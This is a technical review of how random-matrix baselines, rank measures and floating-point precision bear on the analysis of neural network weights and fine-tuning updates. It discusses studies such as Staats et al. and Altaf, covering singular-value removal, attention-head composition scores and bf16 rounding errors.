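*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) compares the weight matrices of trained image classifiers with random matrices. The classifiers were small networks trained on CIFAR-10 for the study and published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. In every layer tested, the gaps between neighbouring singular values matched those of random matrices. The entries of most singular vectors also looked random, except in the vectors with the largest singular values. The paper concludes that most of a weight matrix contains no relevant information, and that what the network learned may be only in the few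 largest singular values.

They did not remove any singular values to test this. They also point out that a matrix can pass these tests and still contain learned information. For example, if a network learns to perfectly copy another network whose weights are random, its own weights will look random too, although they contain everything it has learned.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines three language models, BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama 3.1 8B. Query matrices, which help determine which positions an attention head attends to, had many outliers, while the singular values of the matrices that write attention results back to the residual stream closely followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. Some matrices also had singular values below the lower end of the predicted range, which can happen only if the matrix isn't square.

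Staats and colleagues then compared each singular vector with the principal components of the layer's input activations and took the best match. In one BERT matrix, the best cosine was above 0.5 for vectors whose singular values lay above or below the range. Among 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match would be about 0.13, so the alignment is real and shows that training changed these directions. The model may not need them, though, because each training step changes a weight matrix along its inputs whether or not the change is useful.

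The removal experiments test this more directly. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size. They set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how poorly the model predicts text. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity considerably for every matrix type. In the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a middle tenth.

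Pythia-410m's MLP matrices are four times as long as they are wide, which helps explain why their small singular values can matter. In a noise matrix of that shape, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for about 3 per cent of the total squared size, compared with 0.08 per cent in a square matrix, so removing them changes the matrix much more. Size alone doesn't explain the result, though, because a middle tenth is larger and removing it did less damage.

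The evidence that these values are outliers is weaker than the evidence that they matter. Staats and colleagues calculate the noise level from each matrix's total variance, which includes the large learned values. In a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, if learning adds a fifth to the variance, the predicted lower limit rises from 0.64 to 0.70, and about 2 per cent of pure-noise singular values fall below it and so look like outliers.

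For BERT, they removed a tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning, and use this to explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether removing them harms language models.

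A simpler explanation is that a model can learn during fine-tuning to work without directions removed beforehand, but has no chance to adjust to directions removed afterwards. Fine-tuning the model again after the later removal would help distinguish the two explanations. The Pythia result also suggests that some small singular values matter before any fine-tuning.

One paper tested whether parts of the weights look different from noise, mainly in image networks, while the other tested what happens when those parts are removed from transformers. Their measurements don't contradict each other, and the 2022 paper had already found non-random singular vectors associated with the smallest singular values of a network trained so that its weights changed a lot. But the removal results conflict with the inference that a random-looking part of a matrix is unnecessary.

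An experiment in the appendix of *Small Singular Values Matter* shows why that inference fails. Staats and colleagues trained two image networks, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50 per cent, but the frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use the output of the random layers.

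This matters for pruning methods that remove all singular values below the noise edge. Berlyand and colleagues removed these values from small image networks during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. They report no loss of accuracy, and gains in fully connected networks. Their argument assumes that the random part of a layer does not improve accuracy, but the frozen network is a counterexample if its later layers are not retrained.

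Learned information can also be hidden inside the bulk. Thamm and colleagues trained a network so that its weights barely changed, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer still followed the Marchenko-Pastur law almost exactly. Yet when they replaced that layer's weights with their initial values, accuracy dropped from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. They recommend subtracting the initial weights and analysing the difference, which removes most of the original noise. In this network, the singular vectors for the difference's largest singular values no longer looked random.

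### Heavy tails

The noise edge is most useful when a clear gap separates the bulk from the outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found such a gap in LeNet5, a 1990s digit classifier that they retrained. In one layer, the bulk of the squared singular values ended at about 3.5, with a few values just beyond it and clear outliers up to about 25.

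Martin and Mahoney found no visible edge in the spectra of AlexNet and nearly every other large network they examined. The density of singular values fell gradually into a long tail, and in one AlexNet layer no version of the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted the bulk. They compared these spectra with those of random matrices whose entries are occasionally enormous, which can have power-law tails and no edge. In their account, strong correlations between ordinary weights produce the same kind of spectrum without such extreme entries, and no single singular-value threshold separates signal from noise.

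They also changed a small network's spectrum from random-looking to heavy-tailed by reducing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2. Test accuracy rose as well. They speculated that all large, well-trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra.

Thamm and colleagues disputed the power laws, which they rejected in six of the eight layers they tested. They agree that the tails are heavy, but regard a fitted exponent as a rough description rather than a real property of the network. In *SETOL* (2025), a later theory that builds on the heavy-tail account, outliers still carry much of what lets a network generalise.

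For a baseline, the exact shape of the tail matters less than the lack of a gap. A singular value far above the edge is still evidence against pure noise of the same size. But if the spectrum declines smoothly through the edge, the number of values above it depends heavily on the estimated noise level, so it is a poor count of learned directions.

### Composition scores between attention heads

Random matrices also provide the baseline for measuring how strongly one attention head's output feeds into a later head. Write $B$ for the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream and $A$ for the matrix through which the later head reads from it. Elhage and colleagues compute

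$$\frac{\|AB\|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They calculate this composition score separately for the later head's queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

The score is not zero for unrelated heads. If $A$ has singular values $a_i$ and $B$ has singular values $b_j$, then

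$$\|AB\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i^2\, b_j^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between a direction that the later head reads and one that the earlier head writes. For randomly oriented matrices in $d$ dimensions, each squared cosine averages $1/d$. The sum is then $\|A\|^2\|B\|^2/d$ on average, and the score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, whatever the ranks of the two matrices.

In a 768-dimensional stream, this baseline is 0.036. The highest possible score depends on the singular values. If two heads of size 64 use exactly the same subspace and all their singular values are equal, the score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. A score of 0.1 would therefore be very high for such heads, although it looks small on a scale that runs to 1.

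Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored well below this baseline, which means that the later heads mostly read from directions that the earlier heads didn't write to. Without the subtraction, these small positive scores could look like weak communication. Only the keys of some second-layer heads scored clearly above the baseline, and all of them read from the same first-layer head. These second-layer heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

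Since they had picked out these heads by their high scores, Elhage and colleagues considered whether their explanation was circular. They tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also found that the combined matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matching identical tokens requires. A high composition score doesn't imply either result, so both are separate evidence. (A bug in their matrix software had affected the original diagram of composition scores, and they later published a corrected one.)

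The random baseline has a narrow spread. For two heads of size 64 with equal singular values in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1 per cent of the score, so a score of 0.038 is about five standard deviations above chance. But trained heads are not randomly oriented. If many of them use the same high-variance directions of the residual stream, they will score above $1/\sqrt{d}$ without any specific connection between them. A stricter control pairs the output of a later head with the input of an earlier one. Information can't flow in that direction within a single pass, so a high score there must come from shared geometry.

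## Rank measures of fine-tuning updates compared with noise

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Researchers use the rank of a weight update to describe how many separate directions a model changed in during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A low rank would suggest a small, targeted change, but the exact rank of an update is nearly always the maximum because even slight noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore use softer measures, which can give very different values for the same update.

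### Five measures of rank

The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, where $r$ is the length of its shorter side. The energy is the sum of their squares, and $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is the share of the energy in direction $i$.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions, strongest first, that together hold 90 per cent of the energy.
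- The entropy effective rank, or eRank, divides each singular value by their sum to get $q_i$, and then computes $\exp(-\sum q_i \ln q_i)$. It is $r$ if all the singular values are equal and 1 if only one is above zero.
- The participation ratio is $1/\sum p_i^2$, the formula for effective dimension applied to squared singular values.
- The stable rank is the energy divided by the largest squared singular value, or $1/p_1$.

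A hypothetical 100 by 100 update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. The direction with singular value 10 has 100 of the 199 units of energy, measured as squared singular values. The table compares this update with a random matrix of the same shape, using values from the Marchenko-Pastur law for the random matrix.

| Measure | Invented update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 |
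| 90% energy rank | 81 | 51 |
| eRank | 88 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25 |

This update has full rank by the threshold count but only about two directions by the stable rank. Both results are correct, because the update has one strong direction and 99 weak ones, and the measures differ in how much weight they give to the strong one. They also give opposite answers on whether the update is more or less spread out than noise.

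The participation ratio and stable rank belong to a family of measures,

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

$R_\alpha$ is the number of non-zero directions at $\alpha = 0$, the participation ratio at $\alpha = 2$, and the stable rank in the limit $\alpha \to \infty$. For any matrix, $R_\alpha$ never increases as $\alpha$ grows, so a stable rank lower than the participation ratio is not a finding about the update. Altaf instead reports how far each measure falls below its own value for noise.

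### The stable rank of noise

An $m$ by $n$ noise matrix with standard deviation $s$ has an energy of about $mns^2$ and a largest singular value close to the noise edge, $s(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$. Its stable rank is the energy divided by the square of the edge, which cancels $s$ and leaves

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

For a square matrix this is a quarter of the maximum rank, and for other shapes it is a larger fraction.

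Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which contains nothing learned. For the 896 by 896 matrices, the formula predicts 0.250 of the maximum, and the measured values were 0.251 and 0.252. For the 4,864 by 896 matrices, it predicts 0.490, and the measured value was 0.492. The match was slightly worse for the 128 by 896 matrices (0.527 predicted, about 0.536 measured), because the edge formula is exact only for large matrices.

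Interpreting a stable rank requires knowing the shape of the matrix. After Altaf fine-tuned Qwen on instructions, the updates to its 128 by 896 value matrices had an average stable rank of 0.251. That is less than half the noise value for this shape, although it would be ordinary for noise in a square matrix.

### Fine-tuning updates and noise

Altaf fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. For each model, all four runs used the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of training tokens. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, and no replication or reply seems to have appeared.

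The table gives the results for the instruction updates, as fractions of the maximum rank averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

| Measure | Qwen update | Qwen noise | Gap | SmolLM2 update | SmolLM2 noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.951 | 0.996 | 5% |
| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.755 | 0.908 | 17% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.439 | 0.659 | 33% |
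| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.668 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.354 | 93% |

Altaf began with the threshold count and at first thought that fine-tuning looked almost like noise, but the stable rank suggests the opposite. The strongest direction of a Qwen update has 4.2 per cent of the energy on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise, and many weaker directions hold most of the rest. A single outlier doesn't explain the low stable rank, because removing the top direction only raises it from 0.097 to 0.126.

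The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Counting only singular values that are at least 10 per cent of the largest widens the gap from 2 to 18 per cent in Qwen and from 5 to 52 per cent in SmolLM2.

Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning updates had threshold counts of 0.91 to 0.99, but their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. For three of the pairs, rounding may account for much of the threshold count.

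### Earlier reports of high rank

Earlier papers described fine-tuning updates as high rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves memory by restricting each update to a low rank such as 16. When Llama-2-7B was trained further on code without this restriction, capturing 90 per cent of the updates' energy required 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank.

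The paper examines one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The fine-tuned weights needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90 per cent of their energy, and the update had a similar spectrum. A random matrix of that shape needs about 2,090, so this measure hardly distinguishes these matrices from noise. The paper notes that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produces similar spectra. It adds that a high-rank update doesn't rule out a low-rank one that would work as well, and that it analysed only continued pretraining.

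Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured updates from reinforcement learning and preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters did not change, but the updates had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum rank. They conclude that the few changed parameters span almost everything the matrices can represent.

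The high rank distinguishes these updates from LoRA updates, which are low rank, but random changes would also produce it. Changing a random 5 per cent of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by random amounts would alter about 200 entries in each row, and the update would almost certainly have full rank.

Small differences in these measures can matter. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) compares three training methods partly by the effective rank of their updates, which ranges from 1,398 to 1,506, a difference of 8 per cent. In Altaf's Qwen model, the eRank of noise is only 14 per cent above that of the instruction update. If the models are comparable, the gap between the training methods is more than half the gap between the instruction update and noise.

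### Harder comparisons than noise

Almost anything that training produces is more concentrated than random numbers, so this is a weak test for a weight update. Qwen's pretrained weights have a stable rank of 0.178, which is also far below that of noise.

Altaf found a clearer example by accident. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, descends from a checkpoint published on a separate branch, not from the published base model. The cosine between the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models was 0.00, so they did not even share a random initialisation. Subtracting the base model from the instruction-tuned one, the obvious way to get the instruction update, gave a difference with a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for noise. Each trained matrix has strong directions of its own, and subtracting one matrix from another keeps both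 sets. Altaf therefore could not have detected the mistake from the stable rank, and found it from the cosine between the weights.

A model given the same amount of training on something else is a better baseline for testing whether instruction tuning changes the weights in a distinctive way. The table gives the stable ranks.

| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
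| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, more training | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random initialisations | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, the differences between instructions, Wikipedia and the first code run are too small to distinguish from variation between layers. In SmolLM2, the kind of text clearly matters, because repeating a run with a new seed and new data changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003. But the stable rank for instructions falls between those for Wikipedia and code, so instructions don't stand out in either model.

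The runs can't be matched in every respect. The first code runs used the same number of tokens as the instruction runs but took far fewer training steps, because Python files are long. Altaf added longer code runs to match the steps, and these used about 2.6 times as many tokens. The instruction runs also trained only on the answers, while the other runs trained on every token.

Preference training also gave Qwen's update nearly the same stable rank with real labels (0.053) as in a control run in which Altaf swapped half of the labels (0.055). Altaf ran this test only on Qwen.

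These controls show that a low stable rank cannot be used as evidence of alignment training. Training on shuffled Wikipedia text, which contains little to learn except how often each word occurs, gave the most concentrated updates of all, with 21 per cent of the energy in a single direction in SmolLM2. A concentrated update therefore does not imply that the model learned something small and targeted.

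Altaf doesn't know why this happens. One possible explanation is that the shuffled-text update mainly makes common words more likely. Its strongest directions in Qwen's later layers did favour common words, but so did those of the updates from instructions and code.

### Is post-training superficial?

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

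In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effective rank (eRank) of whole weight matrices, rather than of the updates, before and after post-training in seven pairs of Llama and Qwen3 models. The values were nearly identical. One matrix in Qwen3-14B had an eRank of 935 both times. They infer that post-training largely preserves the directions in the weights, and with them the knowledge from pretraining.

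Besides eRank, their case rests on earlier findings that base and post-trained models have very similar weights, and that post-trained models do better than base models with one attempt at a problem but often worse with many. This would make sense if post-training mainly made a model favour solutions it could already find.

But the inference from eRank fails because eRank depends only on the singular values, not their directions. Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix sends outputs to the wrong places but leaves every singular value the same.

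Altaf tested the inference with a less drastic change, replacing the real post-training update to each matrix in Qwen3-0.6B with a random update of the same size. The real update changed the eRank by 0.13 per cent and the random one by 0.5 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model scored 59.5 per cent. With random updates it scored between 4 and 6 per cent, while the real post-trained model scored 64.5 per cent in its own chat format. Both kinds of update barely changed the eRank, although the random ones ruined the model and the real one made it a working assistant.

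Among finished answers, the damaged models got 7 to 8 per cent correct, compared with 63 per cent for the undamaged base model, so the answers that ran past the length limit don't explain the drop. Altaf ran this test on only one model and one task.

It isn't surprising that a random update barely changes the eRank. The real update is 12.7 per cent of the size of the weights, and a random update of that size is almost perpendicular to them. The squared sizes of the update and the weights therefore add, which makes the combined matrix only 0.8 per cent larger than the original. In all seven base and post-trained pairs that Altaf measured, a random update changed the eRank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one. The real update therefore has some structure. But the tiny change that Wu and colleagues observed is not evidence that post-training is superficial, though Altaf doesn't claim that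 it is deep.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, provide separate evidence that behaviour can change without much change in the singular values. They studied twelve series of post-trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In every case, the singular values before and after training had a cosine above 0.9999. (Sorted lists of positive numbers usually have high cosines. The singular values of a large random square matrix have a cosine of 0.998 with a list of evenly spaced numbers that falls to zero.)

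Qi and colleagues then removed the part of each update that strengthens or weakens the base model's existing directions, and kept the parts that mix those directions or add new ones. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved mathematics scores by at least a point, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points.

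*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor. Multiplying all singular values by the same factor leaves the eRank exactly unchanged, because it depends only on their relative sizes.

Neither the rank nor the size of an update shows how much it changes a model's behaviour. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures an update's effect on next-token probabilities and divides it by the effect of random updates of the same size. For released models, this ratio was about 5 for instruction tuning, 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning and 378 to 22,570 for preference training. It was slightly below 1 for two long stretches of pretraining.

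Part of the difference between instruction tuning and preference training comes from the size of their updates. Instruction tuning changed the weights by about 15 per cent and preference training by 0.1 per cent or less, and the ratio usually falls as an update grows. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B both ways and compared updates of equal size, the ratio was only two to four times higher for preference training.

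Altaf also found that the real update raised perplexity more than a random one did, even though the real update produced a useful assistant. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random update and to 50.1 with the real one.

### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used eRank to edit models. If an update has an eRank of 800, their method keeps the 800 strongest directions and shrinks or removes the rest. They argue that this moves the model slightly back towards its base version and restores some variety in its answers. When they shrank the weaker directions, average scores over five benchmarks rose in all seven models, by 0.38 to 1.71 points.

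The version that removes these directions has no shrinking factor to tune, and it also raised the average in all seven models, by a mean of 0.6 points. If the edit did nothing and each model's average were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise about once in 128 tries. This is some evidence of a small gain.

Individual gains are harder to distinguish from noise. On Qwen3-8B, the shrinking version gained 0.75 points. Average scores varied by almost as much, 0.74 points, when Wu and colleagues removed the weakest 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of directions from the same model's updates. The scores were 74.25, 74.46, 73.84 and 74.58, with no clear trend.

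Altaf points out that the edit changes very little. The eRank of the update is close to its noise value, so in Qwen3-0.6B the edit keeps 83 per cent of the directions and 98.9 per cent of the energy. With the recommended setting, GSM8K accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to +0.8). Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy by 3.4 points. This simpler edit may not work in general, because Wu and colleagues had found that shrinking the whole update of Llama-3.2-1B by more than about 5 per cent quickly made the model worse.

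Wu and colleagues report their largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy rose from 23.7 to 28.8 per cent. Altaf used the same shrinking factor but a different prompt and a shorter length limit, and measured a rise from 25.9 to 26.9 per cent, with an interval for the difference from −2.0 to +3.9 points. Both starting accuracies are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so this model is a poor test of either claim.

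Altaf did not test larger models or Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In thinking mode, Wu and colleagues found that the edit made Qwen3-0.6B more likely to answer correctly at least once in many attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. On GPQA this may only reflect more varied answers, because random guessing is right at least once in four attempts 68 per cent of the time. Their result on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, is harder to explain by guessing. They chose the shrinking factor using AIME problems from the same year, but the version with no factor to choose also improved.

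## Floating-point precision and the digits of a computed value

Every computed cosine, singular value and probability contains some rounding error. This error is usually much smaller than the effects of chance and limited data, but in a few common calculations it can be as large as the result.

### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign, a significand between 1 and 2, and a power of 2 that sets the scale:

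$$\pm\,1.b_1 b_2 \dots b_{p-1} \times 2^e.$$

The first bit of the significand is always 1, so the computer doesn't store it. bf16 stores seven bits after the point, which gives eight significant bits. For example, 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. The nearest significand to 1.6 in bf16 is 205/128, so the computer stores 0.10009765625. A program may print all of these digits, but only the first few match 0.1.

With $p$ significant bits, the unit roundoff is $2^{-p}$.

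| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Decimal digits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 2.4 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 3.3 | 65,504 |
| TF32 | 11 | 0.00049 | 3.3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16.0 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

TF32 is a format that Nvidia's chips use inside matrix multiplications. It has the range of fp32 but only the precision of fp16.

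Because fp16 has a small range, activations can exceed its largest value. This happened when Khatri (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16 for *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, and every stored activation from the middle layer onwards became "not a number".

The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. In bf16 it is 1/128 between 1 and 2, but 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this causes large errors in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The model's logits, its scores for each possible next token, have a median of 1,061, while the top two differ by a median of only 0.73. In fp32 the large offset is harmless, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In bf16 many of the top logits round to the same number, and the model's loss rises from 4.55 to 6.68 nats (units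 of log-probability). With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic the loss is 4.56, so rounding the weights has little effect.

### The order of a sum

Numbers in bf16 between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties chooses the one whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Therefore

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning the result depends on how the terms are grouped. The error can be very large. If a program adds 4,096 ones to a running total in bf16, the total stops at 256. If it adds the ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 4,096.

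*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with less regular numbers. In bf16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first and then adding 0.0027 gives 1. In fp32, both orders give the same answer.

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums into parts and works on them at the same time. How it splits them can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of prompts the model processes together). The same model can therefore give slightly different activations for the same prompt.

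Most GPU programs multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in fp32, which limits rounding error. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, confirmed this by inspecting the machine instructions for the main operations in a language model. They found that most of the error comes from the end of each operation, when the GPU rounds the result to 16 bits to store it.

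Keeping a running total in bf16 can cause large rounding errors. *FLASH-MAXSIM* (2026) studies a search score that finds each query vector's highest similarity to any document vector, then adds up these values. With 1,024 query vectors and 1,024 document vectors, adding in bf16 produced maximum errors of 0.5 to 0.76, which could change the order of the top 20 results.

### Cosines near 1 and near 0

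Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart. A result just below 1 can therefore only be 0.9883, 0.9922, 0.9961 or 1, and anything above about 0.9980 becomes 1. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians, the cosine is about $1 - \theta^2/2$. It rounds to 1 when

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2} < \frac{1}{512}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta < \frac{1}{16} \text{ radian} \approx 3.6^\circ.$$

When a cosine similarity is rounded to bf16, all angles under 3.6 degrees are computed as zero, and the next angle that can appear is 5.1 degrees. For a format with unit roundoff $u$, the limit below which angles are computed as zero is $\sqrt{u}$ radians, or 1.3 degrees in fp16 and 0.014 degrees in fp32. For the Mamba states with an average cosine of 0.9999, nearly all the cosines would have rounded to exactly 1 in either 16-bit format.

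A better way to measure small angles is to scale both vectors to length 1 and compute the length of their difference, which is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. This small number is never subtracted from 1, so it doesn't lose digits that way. The vectors must still be precise enough to resolve the difference between them.

The same loss occurs in other similarity scores. The database Neo4j converts a squared distance $D$ into the score $1/(1+D)$. *Errpedia* (2026) tested it on vectors so close together that $D$ was positive in fp32 but $1 + D$ rounded to 1. The collection contained ten exact matches, but the search returned ten other vectors, all with a perfect score.

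Cosines near zero are much safer. Suppose we round every coordinate of two random 4,096-dimensional unit vectors to bf16 and add up the products in fp32. Rounding changes a coordinate by at most 1/256 of its size, and typically by about 1/600. It therefore adds an error vector of length about 0.0017 to each unit vector. This error has no particular relation to the other vector, so their inner product is typically 0.0017/64, or 0.000026. Both vectors contribute an error of this size, and the errors are independent, so the total is

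$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.000026 \approx 0.00004.$$

The standard deviation of chance cosines in this space is 0.016, about 400 times larger. Storing the final result in bf16 would add an error of at most 0.00012 to a cosine of 0.05, which is also harmless.

*Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) reports a cosine error of about 0.000002 in bf16, measured on 10,000 real text vectors with 768 dimensions. If this error is the amount by which the cosine between a vector and its rounded copy falls below 1, the estimate above predicts 0.0017²/2, or about 0.0000014.

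### Small differences and large coordinates

Subtracting two nearly equal vectors is riskier, because the part they share cancels but their rounding errors don't. If both vectors have length $L$ and relative error $\epsilon$, and their true difference has length $\ell$, the relative error of the computed difference is about

$$\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,\frac{L}{\ell}.$$

If two activations of length 100 differ by a vector of length 1, rounding each to bf16 gives $\epsilon = 0.0017$, and the error is about 24 per cent of the difference. The computed difference still has a cosine of 0.97 with the true one. If the true difference has length 0.1, most coordinates round to the same number in both vectors, a few differ by a whole rounding step, and the cosine drops to about 0.5. This problem produced the false constant in the study of added weight changes.

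A few huge coordinates make rounding error worse. Near 1,000, bf16 numbers are 4 apart. If two activations differ by 0.5 in a coordinate of that size, the computed difference will be 0 about seven times in eight and 4 the rest of the time. If two unrelated difference vectors of length 5 both gain such a jump in the same coordinate, the jumps add 16 or −16 to an inner product that should be near zero, and the squared length of each vector rises to about 41. Rounding in that one coordinate therefore produces a cosine of about 0.39 or −0.39, depending on the signs of the jumps. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 25 standard deviations from zero for random directions.

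Averaging over many examples often reduces rounding error. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) states that rounding errors average to zero when values fall uniformly between neighbouring bf16 numbers, however far apart those numbers are. A large coordinate that hardly varies does not meet this condition. If its value is always close to 1,000.5 in one class and 1,001.5 in the other, both round to 1,000, and the difference between the class means in that coordinate is 0 no matter how many examples the researcher collects.

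### Singular values

A good routine for computing singular values returns the exact singular values of a slightly different matrix, $A + E$. The size of $E$ is roughly the unit roundoff times the largest singular value, multiplied by a modest factor that depends on the size of the matrix. By a result called Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of $E$:

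$$|\sigma_j(A+E) - \sigma_j(A)| \le \|E\|_2 \approx u\,\sigma_1.$$

The possible error is the same for all singular values. If the largest is 100 and the calculation uses fp32, that error is about 0.000006. A singular value of 1 then has about five correct digits, one of 0.001 has about two, and one of 0.000001 may have none.

The smallest singular values also tend to come out too large. Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen (2023), in *Small singular values can increase in lower precision*, explain why this happens in a matrix with more rows than columns. Such a matrix can't produce outputs in every direction. Rounding errors add a small component in the missing directions, and the original output can't cancel this component because the two are perpendicular. In their example, converting a matrix from fp64 to fp32 can raise its smallest singular value from about 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁸ while hardly changing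 the large ones.

To keep such values from counting towards the rank, NumPy's rank function by default ignores singular values below $2u\,\sigma_1$ times the matrix's larger dimension. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in fp32, this cut-off is about 0.0005 times the largest singular value.

Researchers sometimes take a shortcut through the Gram matrix, $A^\top A$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $A$. The covariance matrix of a set of activations is a Gram matrix too, after centring and apart from a constant factor. Each eigenvalue has an error of about $u\,\sigma_1^2$, so a singular value is lost once its square is smaller than that:

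$$\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1} < \sqrt{u}.$$

In fp32, singular values computed from a Gram matrix have a noise floor of 0.00024 times the largest singular value, compared with about 0.00000006 when they are computed directly from the original matrix. Rounding the Gram matrix to bf16 raises the floor to 1/16, so singular values below about 6 per cent of the largest may be meaningless.

*COALA* (2025) illustrates the loss with a small matrix. Here it is with numbers suited to fp32:

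$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.0002 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.00000004 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $A$ are about 1.41 and 0.00014. But fp32 rounds the bottom-right entry of the Gram matrix to 1, so the smaller singular value computed from that matrix is 0. The 0.0002 in $A$ had seven good digits, and adding its square to 1 lost them all.

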